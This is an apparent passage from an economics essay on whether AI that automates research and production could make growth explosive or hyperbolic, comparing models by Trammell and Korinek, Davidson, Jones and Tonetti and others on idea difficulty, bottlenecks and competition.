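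When knowledge becomes obsolete faster, a firm can spend more on research and still end up with a smaller stock of useful knowledge. A firm that spends $100 million a year eventually has a stock worth $1 billion if 10% of it becomes obsolete each year, but only $400 million if 25% does. Ando and colleagues conclude that faster obsolescence slows the growth of the stock and so reduces its contribution to productivity growth.

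They also tested for rivalry directly and found that firms tend to cut their own R&D when rivals spend more, an effect that has strengthened sharply since 1990. This supports the idea that displacement has increased, but the increase came too late to be a likely cause of a slowdown that started in the early 1970s. The records begin in 1976, so they miss the start of the slowdown, and manufacturing is only a small part of the American economy.

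A study of all patenting US firms over 45 years supports part of the argument. According to its abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), firms now produce more patents per unit of R&D than they used to, and the link between a firm's growth in patents and its growth in output per worker has remained fairly steady. However, patents are an imperfect count of ideas because companies can file more of them to protect the same invention or to keep competitors out of a market.

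These results don't directly contradict those of Bloom and colleagues, because they measure firms' returns on R&D, not how much growth researchers produce. A firm's return includes sales to customers it takes from competitors, which add nothing to total output, so firms could earn more from research while the economy gains less from it. The β of about 3 would still describe how much national growth researchers produce, but it would partly reflect competition between firms, which patent law and market structure can change, as well as the difficulty of making discoveries.

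Displacement is a weaker explanation for chips and crops. Even when a new chip replaces an older one, transistor density rises by the full improvement. The 18-fold increase in the effort needed to double density is therefore hard to explain unless discoveries have become harder to make.

### Whether one β fits both eras

The growing difficulty of finding new ideas seems to have mattered much less before modern times. Kremer's simplest model sets β to 0, while Bloom and colleagues' data imply a β of about 3 for the past century. If λ is 1 and land accounted for a third of output, a β of 3 would have kept the Malthusian economy from accelerating.

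Philip Trammell, who wrote *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* with Korinek, used to think that β rises as technology advances. He told Epoch AI, a research organisation, in an interview that he had compared Kremer's results with those of Bloom and colleagues and extrapolated the trend. He had expected ideas to become harder to find at an increasing rate until technology reached its physical limits or progress became too slow to ever get close to them.

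He now thinks the two results are not comparable. For the Malthusian past, researchers measure progress by how many more people the economy could support. Modern growth mostly gives each person new and better products. A method that doubles the wheat harvest and a method that improves a telephone both count as technology, but knowing how hard it is to find one doesn't necessarily help predict how hard it is to find the other.

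Trammell's other reason is that much modern research is done for profit, and a firm may stop investing if competitors can quickly replace its products. Patents and a culture of entrepreneurship may have led to a burst of invention around the Industrial Revolution. If that burst later weakened for commercial reasons, a model in which growth can slow only because ideas get harder to find would give too high an estimate of β. He cites Bessen's work as an example, though he is not sure it is entirely right.

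The gap may also be smaller than it looks. If λ is 1 and land accounted for only about 15% of output, Roodman's lower estimate of B is consistent with a β of 3 in both eras. Kremer's method would underestimate β if research effort grew faster than population in the past, as it did in Jones's simulation of inventors' rewards.

There is therefore no good evidence that β has either risen steadily or stayed constant through history. β also varies widely between industries today, so a change in the mix of industries could change the β for the whole economy even if nothing changed within any industry. Forecasting with a single value of β requires assuming that future research will resemble the research of the past century.

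### Growth when the population stops rising

The United Nations projects that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then fall. Japan and China, which both have large research workforces, are already losing population. In a semi-endogenous model without AI, population decline eventually slows technological progress, because the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever.

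Suppose technology now improves by 1% a year, λ is 1 and β is 3. The table shows the research equation's results if the number of researchers changes at different rates from now on.

| Yearly change in researchers | Technology after 100 years | Growth rate after 100 years | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3% | 2.7 times today's level | 1% | Steady growth of 1% |
| +1% | 1.8 times | 0.44% | Growth approaches 0.33% |
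| 0% | 1.6 times | 0.25% | Ever slower growth without a limit |
| −0.5% | 1.5 times | 0.18% | Limit of 1.9 times today's level |
| −1% | 1.4 times | 0.13% | Limit of 1.6 times today's level |

With a constant number of researchers, technology takes about 230 years to double and nearly 1,900 more to double again.

A shrinking number of researchers sets an upper limit:

(final technology / present technology)^β = 1 + β × g / (λ × d)

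Here g is the current growth rate of technology and d is the rate at which the number of researchers falls. If that number falls by 1% a year forever, all future researchers together will do only as much work as today's workforce would do in 100 years. So when λ is 1, technology never advances further than a workforce of today's size would take it in a century.

Jones studied what happens if the population keeps shrinking in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). He called the outcome an "empty planet", in which living standards level off while the population gradually disappears. The usual forecast is steady growth in income per person, and the difference comes entirely from the assumption about population. Birth rates could recover, and even if they don't, the most severe effects would take centuries.

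Better-educated researchers could make up for some of the missing people, but probably not permanently. If twenty years of schooling doubles what a researcher can do, the next generation still has to spend twenty years reaching the same level. Better education could replace growth in the number of researchers only if people whose parents knew twice as much learned twice as fast. Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do.

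There may be more room to increase the number of researchers. Jones points out that many potential inventors in China and India never had the opportunity to become inventors, and that barriers have also discouraged women from doing so. With an r of 1/3, a tenfold increase in research effort would eventually make technology about 2.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. If the increase took a century, it would add about 2.3% a year to the growth of research effort, enough to offset a substantial fall in population. Once the new researchers were all at work, the total number of researchers would again depend on population. Jones also suggests that AI could assist or replace human researchers, which would let research effort grow even while the population shrinks.

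## What automating research does to the scale effect

If machines did the research, the scale effect would remain, because more researchers would still produce more ideas. But research input would then depend on how many machines the economy can afford, instead of on the number of people.

Whether growth then accelerates depends largely on what else the machines can do. If they only do research, new ideas raise output too slowly to support the extra research the next ideas require. If machines also do much of the work of producing goods and services, the same ideas raise output much more.

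### Machines that only do research

Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can do all the research but production still needs people. Extra machines add little to output without more workers to operate them or better technology to make those workers more productive. Output is therefore roughly proportional to A × L, where A is the level of technology and L is now the number of workers. The stock of machines, K, grows in step with output because the economy invests a steady share of what it produces.

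With machines as the researchers, the research equation is:

g_A = c × A^(−β) × K^λ

Since K is proportional to A × L, this becomes:

g_A = c × A^(λ−β) × L^λ

The constant c has a different value in the second equation, but the important change is in the exponent on A, which was −β when people did the research and is now λ − β. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3. When technology doubles, the economy can afford twice as many machine researchers, but ideas become eight times as hard to find, so technology grows a quarter as fast as before. With a fixed number of human researchers, it would grow an eighth as fast.

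So the feedback loop exists, but it is too weak to make growth accelerate. Growth would be hyperbolic only if λ were larger than β, that is, if r, the returns to research, were above 1. The estimate of r for the US economy is about 1/3.

Steady growth still requires a growing population. If population grows at rate n, technology's long-run growth rate is r × n with human researchers and r × n / (1 − r) with machine researchers. When r is 1/3 and population grows by 1% a year, automating research raises technology's long-run growth rate from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. If the population stops growing, technological progress gradually slows in both cases. Each doubling then takes four times as long as the one before with machine researchers, and eight times as long with human researchers.

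The long-run rate leaves out a possibly large temporary surge. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. Spending on computing also has room to grow, since information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US output.

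To see how such a surge would fade, suppose λ is 1, β is 3, and technology is growing by 1% a year when automation multiplies research effort by ten. Suppose also that the population stays constant from then on. Growth jumps to 10% a year. Technology doubles in about 15 years, instead of the 69 it would take at 1%, but by then growth has fallen to 2.5%. After 45 years, technology is at about 3.2 times its starting level, and growth is back to 1%.

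Machines that can do every job in production seem possible in principle, and faster research during those 45 years would bring them sooner. Trammell and Korinek therefore suggest that the surge would be temporary if research remained the only automated sector, but that in practice it could lead to a permanent acceleration by speeding up the automation of everything else.

The returns to research could also be higher for machines than for people. Human researchers have separate brains that exchange information slowly, whereas extra computing power can go into one larger AI system, so λ might be higher. The average ability of researchers also seems to have fallen as a growing share of people have gone into research, but a company can run many copies of its best model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that r would be about 3/5 without this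 decline, which is nearly twice the usual figure but still below 1.

### When machines also produce goods

In the research-only case, extra machines added nothing to output unless technology improved or the number of workers increased. Now suppose machines also contribute to production in their own right:

output = A × K^(1−θ)

θ is again the share of output due to inputs that higher output cannot increase. Today these inputs are mostly human labour rather than land. The equation holds the amounts of labour and land constant.

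The derivation is the same as for the Malthusian economy, with machines in place of people. If K stays in proportion to output, K rises with A^(1/θ). Putting this into the research equation gives:

g_A ∝ A^(λ/θ − β)

Growth is hyperbolic when λ/θ > β, or equivalently when r > θ. Population growth had to meet the same condition to accelerate in the farming era.

The table shows what happens each time technology doubles, once the stock of machines has caught up with output. It assumes that machines do all the research, λ is 1 and β is 3, so r is 1/3. The figures are calculated from the equations, not estimated from data.

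| What machines do in production | θ | Machines multiply by | Ideas become harder by | Growth rate of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing without more workers or better technology | 1 | 2 | 8 | Falls to a quarter |
| Same share as today, about 40% | 0.6 | 3.2 | 8 | Falls to 40% of its previous value |
| Two thirds | 0.33 | 8 | 8 | Stays the same |
| Everything, with land fixed | 0.05 | About 1 million | 8 | Rises enormously |

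The first row is the research-only case from the previous section. The second is perhaps more realistic, because firms can usually produce somewhat more by adding machines without hiring anyone. Growth still does not accelerate in the second row, but the long-run gain is larger. With a θ of 0.6, automating research raises technology's long-run growth from one third of population growth to three quarters, compared with one half in the first row. An r of 3/5 would put the second row exactly at the threshold for hyperbolic growth, so the conclusion that automating research alone cannot cause hyperbolic growth is less secure than the first row suggests.

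The third row marks the boundary at an r of 1/3. To reach it, machines would have to take over enough production work to reduce θ from 0.6 to 0.33. If labour accounts for all of the 0.6, that means about 44% of the production work people now do, measured by wages. If labour accounts for 0.55 and land for 0.05, the figure is about 48%. Both figures assume that automating a task transfers its share of output, unchanged, from workers to machines. If the remaining tasks were bottlenecks, their share would grow as the automated tasks became cheaper, and automating half the work would not be enough.

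Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, studied a more general case in which machines do only part of the research as well. Their condition for hyperbolic growth can be written as:

ξ / θ > β

Here ξ (xi) is the exponent on machines in the research equation. When machines do all the research, ξ equals λ and the condition is again r > θ. Davidson assumes that machines now account for 40% of both production and research. The left side is then 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, but with a β of 3 it would have to exceed 3.

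Starting from those shares and ignoring land, the condition gives the following thresholds:

| Human research work automated | Human production work that must also be automated |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 58% | 58% |
| All | 44% |

If machines took over all the research but no more of production, ξ would be 1, and hyperbolic growth would require it to be more than 1.8. But if machines took over four fifths of the production work that people now do, growth could become hyperbolic even without further automation of research. Better technology would then raise output so much that the economy could buy far more research equipment, which already contributes to research.

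The third row of thresholds corresponds to Davidson's tipping point, where capital's share reaches 75% in both sectors. He thought this could happen by the end of the century. That would require automation to speed up considerably, because capital's share had risen by only about 5% in the previous 20 years and at that pace would take well over a century to reach 75%.

The table's last row, where θ is 0.05, applies only if land and other natural resources remain a small part of the economy. Trammell and Korinek report that their share of output is below 5% and not noticeably rising, and that people use less than 1/5,000 as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. But θ could rise if machines became plentiful and resources did not. If r is 1/3, growth would start to slow once the resource share passed one third. Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of accelerating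 growth before then if both sectors are automated soon.

### How strongly growth would accelerate

A millionfold increase in machines for each doubling of technology is unrealistic because it assumes that the stock of machines adjusts fully to higher output, as Kremer's simplest model assumed for population. Factories take time to build, so technology would double many times before the machines caught up. This delay doesn't change the condition r > θ, but it makes the acceleration much gentler.

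Erdil and Besiroglu allow for the time it takes to accumulate machines. In the notation used here, they find that the growth rate of output rises with output to a power of at least:

(r − θ) / (1/β + 1 − θ)

With an r of 1/3, a β of 3 and a θ of 0.05, this power is about 0.22. It plays the same role as the growth exponent B in Roodman's curve, which he estimated at 0.55. Each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by about 17%, compared with 46% on Roodman's curve. For growth to rise from 3% to 30% by this route alone, the economy would have to become more than 30,000 times as large. On Roodman's curve, a 66-fold increase would be enough.

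So even if AGI restored the feedback loop completely, growth might not return to the old curve. A larger economy would again grow faster, but how much faster depends on β and θ, which are different for a machine economy than for a farming one. If growth reached 30% within a few decades, most of the increase would probably come from a jump when machines first replaced workers, rather than from the gradual acceleration afterwards.

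### Automating production alone

That jump does not require any change in research. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek describe, machines can do every job in production, including building more machines. If each machine produces enough in a year to pay for one new machine, and the economy saves 20% of its output, then even with no improvement in technology, the stock of machines grows by 20% a year, minus whatever wears out.

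This kind of growth has no scale effect. A larger economy has more machines but grows at the same rate as a smaller one. If technology also improves at a steady rate, growth speeds up only because the machines get better over time, not because a larger economy has more ideas.

Land limits this process, but maybe not by much. Suppose better technology directly adds 1% a year to output. With a capital share of one third and a constant number of workers, the economy grows by about 1.5% a year, because higher output also pays for more machines. If automation leaves land as the only fixed input, with a 5% share, the same technological progress produces growth of 20% a year. Davidson describes a model by Hanson with a similar result. In that model, the productivity of computers doubles every two years, and replacing all workers with computers raises growth from 4.3% to 45% a year.

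Erdil and Besiroglu tried to estimate how cheap a machine worker would have to be. They assumed that technology does not improve and that the economy can invest in machine workers as well as ordinary capital. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if:

cost per machine worker < $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

If the brain performs 10^15 calculations a second and software can match its efficiency, enough hardware for one worker would cost an estimated $15,000. The economy would have to save about 20% of its output, which is close to what Western countries have saved in the past.

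The result is very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. If matching the brain takes 10^16 calculations a second, each AI worker costs ten times as much, and a saving rate of 20% gives growth of only about 6%. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, and at that rate a tenfold difference in cost would disappear in about eight years. Their estimate leaves out robots, which many jobs would need, and assumes that hardware wears out slowly. If 30% of it had to be replaced each year, the required saving rate would be about 40%.

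Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss an objection to the idea of growth without better technology. If the number of people doubles and output doubles with it, consumption per person can stay the same. But if the number of machine workers doubles, output can double only if the existing people consume twice as much or the economy invests more. People might soon run out of things to buy unless researchers invented new ones. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth considerably harder if AI could not speed up research. But they point out that most people could become many times richer by reaching the living standards of the wealthiest, which requires no new inventions. This would allow a large one-time increase in output, but not indefinite growth.

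Firms may also eventually automate production without any great advance in AI. If a machine that can do every job exists at some fixed price, firms have no reason to buy it while wages are low. As technology improves, wages rise until the machine costs less than the workers it replaces. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably begin at some point even if machines never become cheaper. But wages might have to rise for centuries first, so we can't use this argument to predict when.

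### When output does not buy the computing power

Automating all work does not lead to hyperbolic growth if higher output cannot be used to add machine researchers. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AGI can do every kind of work, including science, given enough computing power. The model assumes that computing power grows at a constant rate, g_Q, regardless of output.

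In Restrepo's model, a kind of work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless that work also expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Producing energy and advancing science are possible examples. Other work, perhaps including the arts and hospitality, is supplementary, so people may keep doing it without holding back growth. As computing power becomes plentiful, machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. In the version with science, Restrepo treats all work as a bottleneck for simplicity.

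His equation for science is the research equation with λ equal to 1 and computing power as the main long-run input. If a constant share of computing power goes to science, the long-run results are:

growth of technology = g_Q / β

growth of output = g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

The first result is the old formula r × n, with computing power replacing the number of researchers. The scale effect remains, since more computing power for science still leads to better technology. Output rises by more than computing power does, because machine workers become both more numerous and more productive.

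The world's computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. If computing power grows by 30% a year and β is 3, Restrepo's formulas imply that technology grows by 10% a year and output by 40%. This is explosive growth by Davidson's definition, but it isn't hyperbolic, because the growth rate doesn't rise. The historical figure may be a poor guide to an economy run by AGI. For physical work, Restrepo interprets computing power as a bundle that includes energy, and energy supplies have never grown nearly as fast as the computing capacity of chips.

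Restrepo's model also gives a reason to divide computing power between science and production. With the numbers above, output would grow by 40% a year with a mixture, 30% if all computing power went to production, and 10% if it all went to science. If people care almost as much about the future as the present, the best long-run share for science is about a quarter. That share should start higher, because early discoveries make all later computing power more productive.

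Restrepo's conclusion that AGI does not lead to infinite output follows from his assumption about computing power. If the economy instead spent a fixed share of its output on chips and power stations, the supply of computing power would grow faster as output did. Since machines do all the work in his model and nothing else is fixed, θ would be close to 0, and growth would be hyperbolic for any r above 0. Restrepo acknowledges that an explosion in output would require an explosive increase in computing power.

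The disagreement with Trammell and Korinek is therefore about the supply of computing power, not about how research works. A fixed growth rate may be the better assumption for a few years, because chip factories and power stations take time to build even when more money is available. Over several decades, a much richer economy would presumably build more of both. The model still usefully shows that growth could stay exponential even if machines did all the research and more machines produced more ideas.

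### The arguments for explosive growth

Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, uses this mechanism to argue that explosive growth is a serious possibility. He imagines that Google announces robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. Labour could then be accumulated again, so he thinks we should by default expect growth to accelerate as it did before the demographic transition.

Davidson reaches the same conclusion from models that economists built to explain steady modern growth. In these models, extra capital becomes less and less useful when there are too few people to work with it. If AI could do that work instead, this limit would disappear, and he finds that most of the models he examined would then give faster growth for plausible parameter values.

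To check whether the growing difficulty of research would prevent this, he assumes that land accounts for 10% of both production and research and that everything else is automated. This makes ξ / θ equal to 0.9/0.1, or 9. That is well above the threshold of 3 needed to meet the condition, even though he estimates β from the discouraging research record of the past century.

This second argument is stronger than the comparison with the past. If r and the land share were both 1/3 in the farming era, the feedback loop was too weak to make growth accelerate. In a fully automated economy, where land has a share of 5 or 10%, the loop would easily be strong enough. Machine researchers could therefore produce accelerating growth even if growing populations never did.

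Erdil and Besiroglu make the case in terms of returns to scale, or how much output rises when the economy doubles every input that it can accumulate. They show that growth is hyperbolic if:

r + d > 1

Here d measures the returns to doubling all the accumulable inputs except technology. If d is 1, a second copy of every factory and its machine workers doubles output. Because d equals 1 − θ, the condition r > θ means that growth is hyperbolic when d is above 1 − r, which is 0.68 if r is 0.32. At a d of 0.68, doubling these inputs would raise output by only 60%, so growth could accelerate even if doubling them fell well short of doubling output.

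Research would have to become much harder than the historical data suggest to defeat this argument. With everything automated and a land share of 5%, r would have to fall below 0.05, less than a sixth of its estimated value. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that unexpectedly difficult research blocks explosive growth at between 1% and 10%, partly because rapid growth in the number of machine workers could be enough to cause explosive growth without better technology. Their argument is much more vulnerable to the possibility that people remain necessary for a large part of production, since θ would then stay high and d may be well below 0.68.

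Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI is developed in time by a chance of more than one third that it would then cause explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth about as likely as not (33% to 66%) if AGI arrives this century, and they call any probability below 20% unreasonably low. These probabilities are judgements rather than outputs of a growth model. They reflect how far to trust models that economists have tested on growth of a few percent a year when those models predict growth ten times as fast.

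## Why automated research might not speed up growth

The argument for explosive growth depends on more machine researchers continuing to produce more discoveries, and on those discoveries continuing to raise output. This could fail even if the machines are as capable as human scientists. Some essential tasks may still need people, adding researchers may stop speeding up progress, and companies may have little reason to invent things that competitors will soon replace. Research also needs experiments, data and energy, which intelligence alone cannot supply.

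### How one slow task limits the rest

Suppose a research project consists of two equally important tasks, analysis and experiments. If a laboratory becomes ten times as productive at analysis, its overall gain depends on how well extra analysis can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. Tasks with an ε below 1 are gross complements, so even unlimited amounts of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

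When ε is 0.5, the project's output is:

output = 2 / (1/analysis + 1/experiments)

Both tasks start at 1, so output is also 1. The table shows what happens when the laboratory does more analysis but no more experiments.

| Amount of analysis | Output if ε is 0.3 | Output if ε is 0.5 | Output if ε is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited |

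With an ε of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in analysis raises output by 82%, but the next raises it by only 9% because experiments have become the bottleneck. The laboratory can move its analysts to experiments. If this doubles the number of experiments, it raises the limit on output from 2 to 4 times the original level but doesn't remove it.

In the equations behind the case for explosive growth, machines' share of output is fixed, which corresponds to an ε of 1. The equations therefore leave out this kind of limit.

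### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much bottlenecks have mattered in the US economy. They set ε at 0.3, partly because most studies find that capital cannot easily replace labour. They also note that businesses have far more computing power than they did in 2000, but the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

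The automation estimates come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which was asked to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each decade. Across US private business, the automated share of tasks rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

Jones and Tonetti combine these estimates with official productivity data and infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. But if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would have been lost, even with better machines, because the tasks still done by people would have held output back.

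These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If machines took over tasks half as fast as it estimated, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth. In one version, machines keep improving as fast as they have in US business on average. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Both versions use a λ of 1 and a β of 3.

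| | Machines improve as in US business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060 |
| Strength of the feedback loop (growth is hyperbolic above 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

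Growth accelerates in both versions because new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the US business version, this feedback loop is slightly too weak to produce hyperbolic growth. Growth would eventually settle at about 19% a year, but it rises so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only slightly above the old trend.

The figures in the table are for a case where the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth in the US business version eventually falls towards 0.5% a year. If machines can take over every task, growth explodes. But growth is almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so data from the coming decades might not show which one is right.

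The simulations can't isolate the effect of automating research, because the economy in the model buys research with ordinary output, so machines take over research and production at the same pace. If AI automated research first, ideas for better machines could arrive sooner than in either version. The computer-industry version starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are better read as illustrations than as forecasts.

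In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about the same work, Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts largely to the weight economists give to bottlenecks.

### How quickly machines must take over tasks

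*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors whose discoveries help one another. It concludes that growth can become faster than exponential despite bottlenecks, as long as machines take over tasks quickly enough.

Jones and Tonetti's equations give a rough idea of how quick that would have to be. Suppose machines become so productive that only the human tasks limit output, and workers move to whichever tasks remain. If f is the automation share, then:

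output per worker ∝ (1 − f)^(−1/(1−ε))

With an ε of 0.3, halving the share of tasks that humans do multiplies output per worker by about 2.7. Part of the gain comes from having twice as many workers for each remaining task, and the rest from having fewer bottlenecks.

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Time to halve the human tasks | Growth in output per worker |
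|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, as in US business since 1950 | 41 years | 2.4% |
| 4%, as in the computer industry | 17 years | 5.7% |
| 21% | 3.3 years | 30% |

Growth is exponential if the yearly growth rate stays the same. For that rate to keep rising, machines must take over a rising percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. To reach 30% yearly growth, they would have to take over tasks about twelve times as fast as they have since 1950.

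*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI research. If the set of tasks only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks make up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually determine its pace. In the paper's model, AI systems must also become more efficient, so that more of them can work at once. Otherwise the number of AI researchers stays fixed and progress slows.

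Even a permanent bottleneck would allow a lot of growth. If the share of tasks done by people fell from today's 19% to 3% and stayed there, the formula gives roughly a 14-fold increase in output per worker, enough for about ten years of growth at 30%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking the work of AI systems could be the last bottleneck, and that even 1% of essential human oversight would prevent a singularity, in which output becomes infinite. But with 1% of tasks left to people, the formula still gives about a 67-fold increase, so growth could be explosive for more than a decade.

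These large gains require displaced workers to do the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive AI in half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than 20%, assuming nobody moves into the other half. If the displaced workers doubled the labour in the remaining jobs, the same equation would give a gain of about 48%.

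Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks.

### How many research tasks AI can do

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) applies the same reasoning to a single laboratory or research field. He asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would make progress if AI could do some of its tasks, and mostly uses an ε of 0.5.

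That value comes from a study Benjamin Jones co-wrote of how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It found an ε below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. The study covered people rather than machines, so the value for AI could differ. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but his own field, economics, has not sped up by nearly as much.

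In his main example, a third of the research budget pays for machines and other non-labour inputs, and the rest pays for people.

| Change | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely good at all the tasks they already do | 2.25 times |
| AI becomes infinitely good at half of those tasks, and the other half do not improve | 1.44 times |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
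| Machines become infinitely good and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

The number of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least about half of the tasks human researchers now do, however intelligent it was. If it took over 80%, machines would have to become only about ten times as productive to achieve the same speedup.

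These results measure the initial gain from a fixed budget and leave out the feedback from output to research, so they can't show whether growth would be hyperbolic. On the other hand, a large gain in one field may do little for the economy if other fields advance slowly. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy.

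Trammell doubts that work divides neatly into tasks. In his interview with Epoch AI, he repeats an example from Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI. She had to explain a problem to him by email and then discuss it in a video call. An AI system might have written the email faster, but she would then have had to learn its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself.

In Mishkin's example, automating the email brings no gain until AI can also handle the call, and then the whole gain arrives at once. A model that considers each task separately would predict a gain from automating the email alone. Trammell concludes that task-based models may predict the effects of AI too early and make them look too gradual.

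### More code but few more releases

Software provides some evidence of a bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%.

Suppose developers wrote code 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before. Releases would increase by 30% if coding had originally taken about 36% of the work time. The other 64% might include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. Under these assumptions, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about 56%.

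The gap could have other causes. The 180% is the top of a range, so comparing it with 30% may exaggerate the usual difference. Some of the extra code may have been of little use, and developers may have put more improvements into each release. The figures also can't show how long a bottleneck would last, because AI may learn to do more of the reviewing and testing. And they measure software development, which often produces new products without discoveries that other researchers could use.

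### When more researchers stop helping

The research equation sets no maximum speed for progress, even when λ is below 1. Trammell thinks this can't be right, because even an infinite number of engineers could improve a factory's assembly line only so much in five minutes.

The table compares the research equation with a hypothetical case in which progress is capped at ten times today's speed.

| Researchers compared with today | Speed if λ is 1 | Speed if λ is 0.5 | Speed with a ceiling of 10 |
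|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 9.9 |

If there is a maximum rate of economic growth, building more machine researchers gets the economy to that rate sooner but does not raise it. As the number of researchers grows, adding more has less effect on growth.

Even if technology could grow by at most 1.5% a year, a fully automated economy with a land share of 5% could grow by 30% a year, which is explosive but not hyperbolic. If ideas also got harder to find, the ceiling on growth would fall.

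Trammell also thinks AI might raise the ceiling, because one larger system avoids the slow exchange of information between separate brains. Writing and the internet have already made it easier to divide a large project among many people who each understand only a small part of it, and AI could go much further.

Trammell's point is persuasive when poor coordination limits research, but less so when a physical process does, because a larger AI system can't make the assembly line run through a day's production in five minutes. He concludes that the research equation may overestimate or underestimate progress, but still finds it useful for forecasts that don't go far beyond past experience.

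### When competitors replace inventions too soon

Some economists, following Joseph Schumpeter, explain innovation by temporary monopolies. A company pays for research because a new product will earn high profits until a competitor replaces it with a better one. If replacements come too quickly, the product may not earn enough to cover the cost of inventing it. Trammell sees signs of this problem in the market for language models, where companies spend heavily on a new model and customers soon switch to a better one.

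Suppose a product costs $100 million to develop and earns $50 million a year until a better one replaces it. Ignoring interest, the company breaks even if the product lasts two years. Now suppose AI makes research four times as fast but no cheaper. If companies innovated four times as fast, each product would last only six months and earn $25 million. They would therefore do less research until products lasted two years again, and innovation would be no faster than before.

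If AI also cut the cost of each invention to $25 million, six months of profits would pay for one, and companies could innovate four times as often. The objection is therefore strongest if automation makes research faster without making it cheaper. Trammell describes a version in which research already depends only on capital spending, so automating it changes nothing. He considers that version too extreme and, if he has to choose, thinks Charles Jones's model is closer to the truth.

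There is also some evidence that quick replacement has not yet discouraged research much. Ando, Bessen and Wang found that American companies increased R&D spending even though their knowledge seemed to become obsolete faster. Governments can also pay for research that no company would find profitable.

Competition could also change what companies try to invent. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that invent by combining existing ideas. Combining ideas from very different fields is less likely to succeed, but produces a larger advance when it does. AI helps most with these distant combinations, but it also helps competitors, which shortens each company's monopoly.

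In this model, automating a small share of research tasks can encourage companies to attempt more ambitious inventions. Beyond a certain share, the threat from competitors can outweigh the help from automation, and companies turn to smaller, safer improvements. Knowledge may still grow faster because improvements come more often. But if the improvements become small enough, growth rises at first and then falls as automation continues.

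The evidence on whether AI makes research more ambitious is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers from 1980 to 2025. It found that natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. Another study found that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, led to more research on proteins whose structures had been unknown. Neither study directly tests the model, since most scientists don't depend on a temporary monopoly to fund their work.

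### Experiments, data, energy and land

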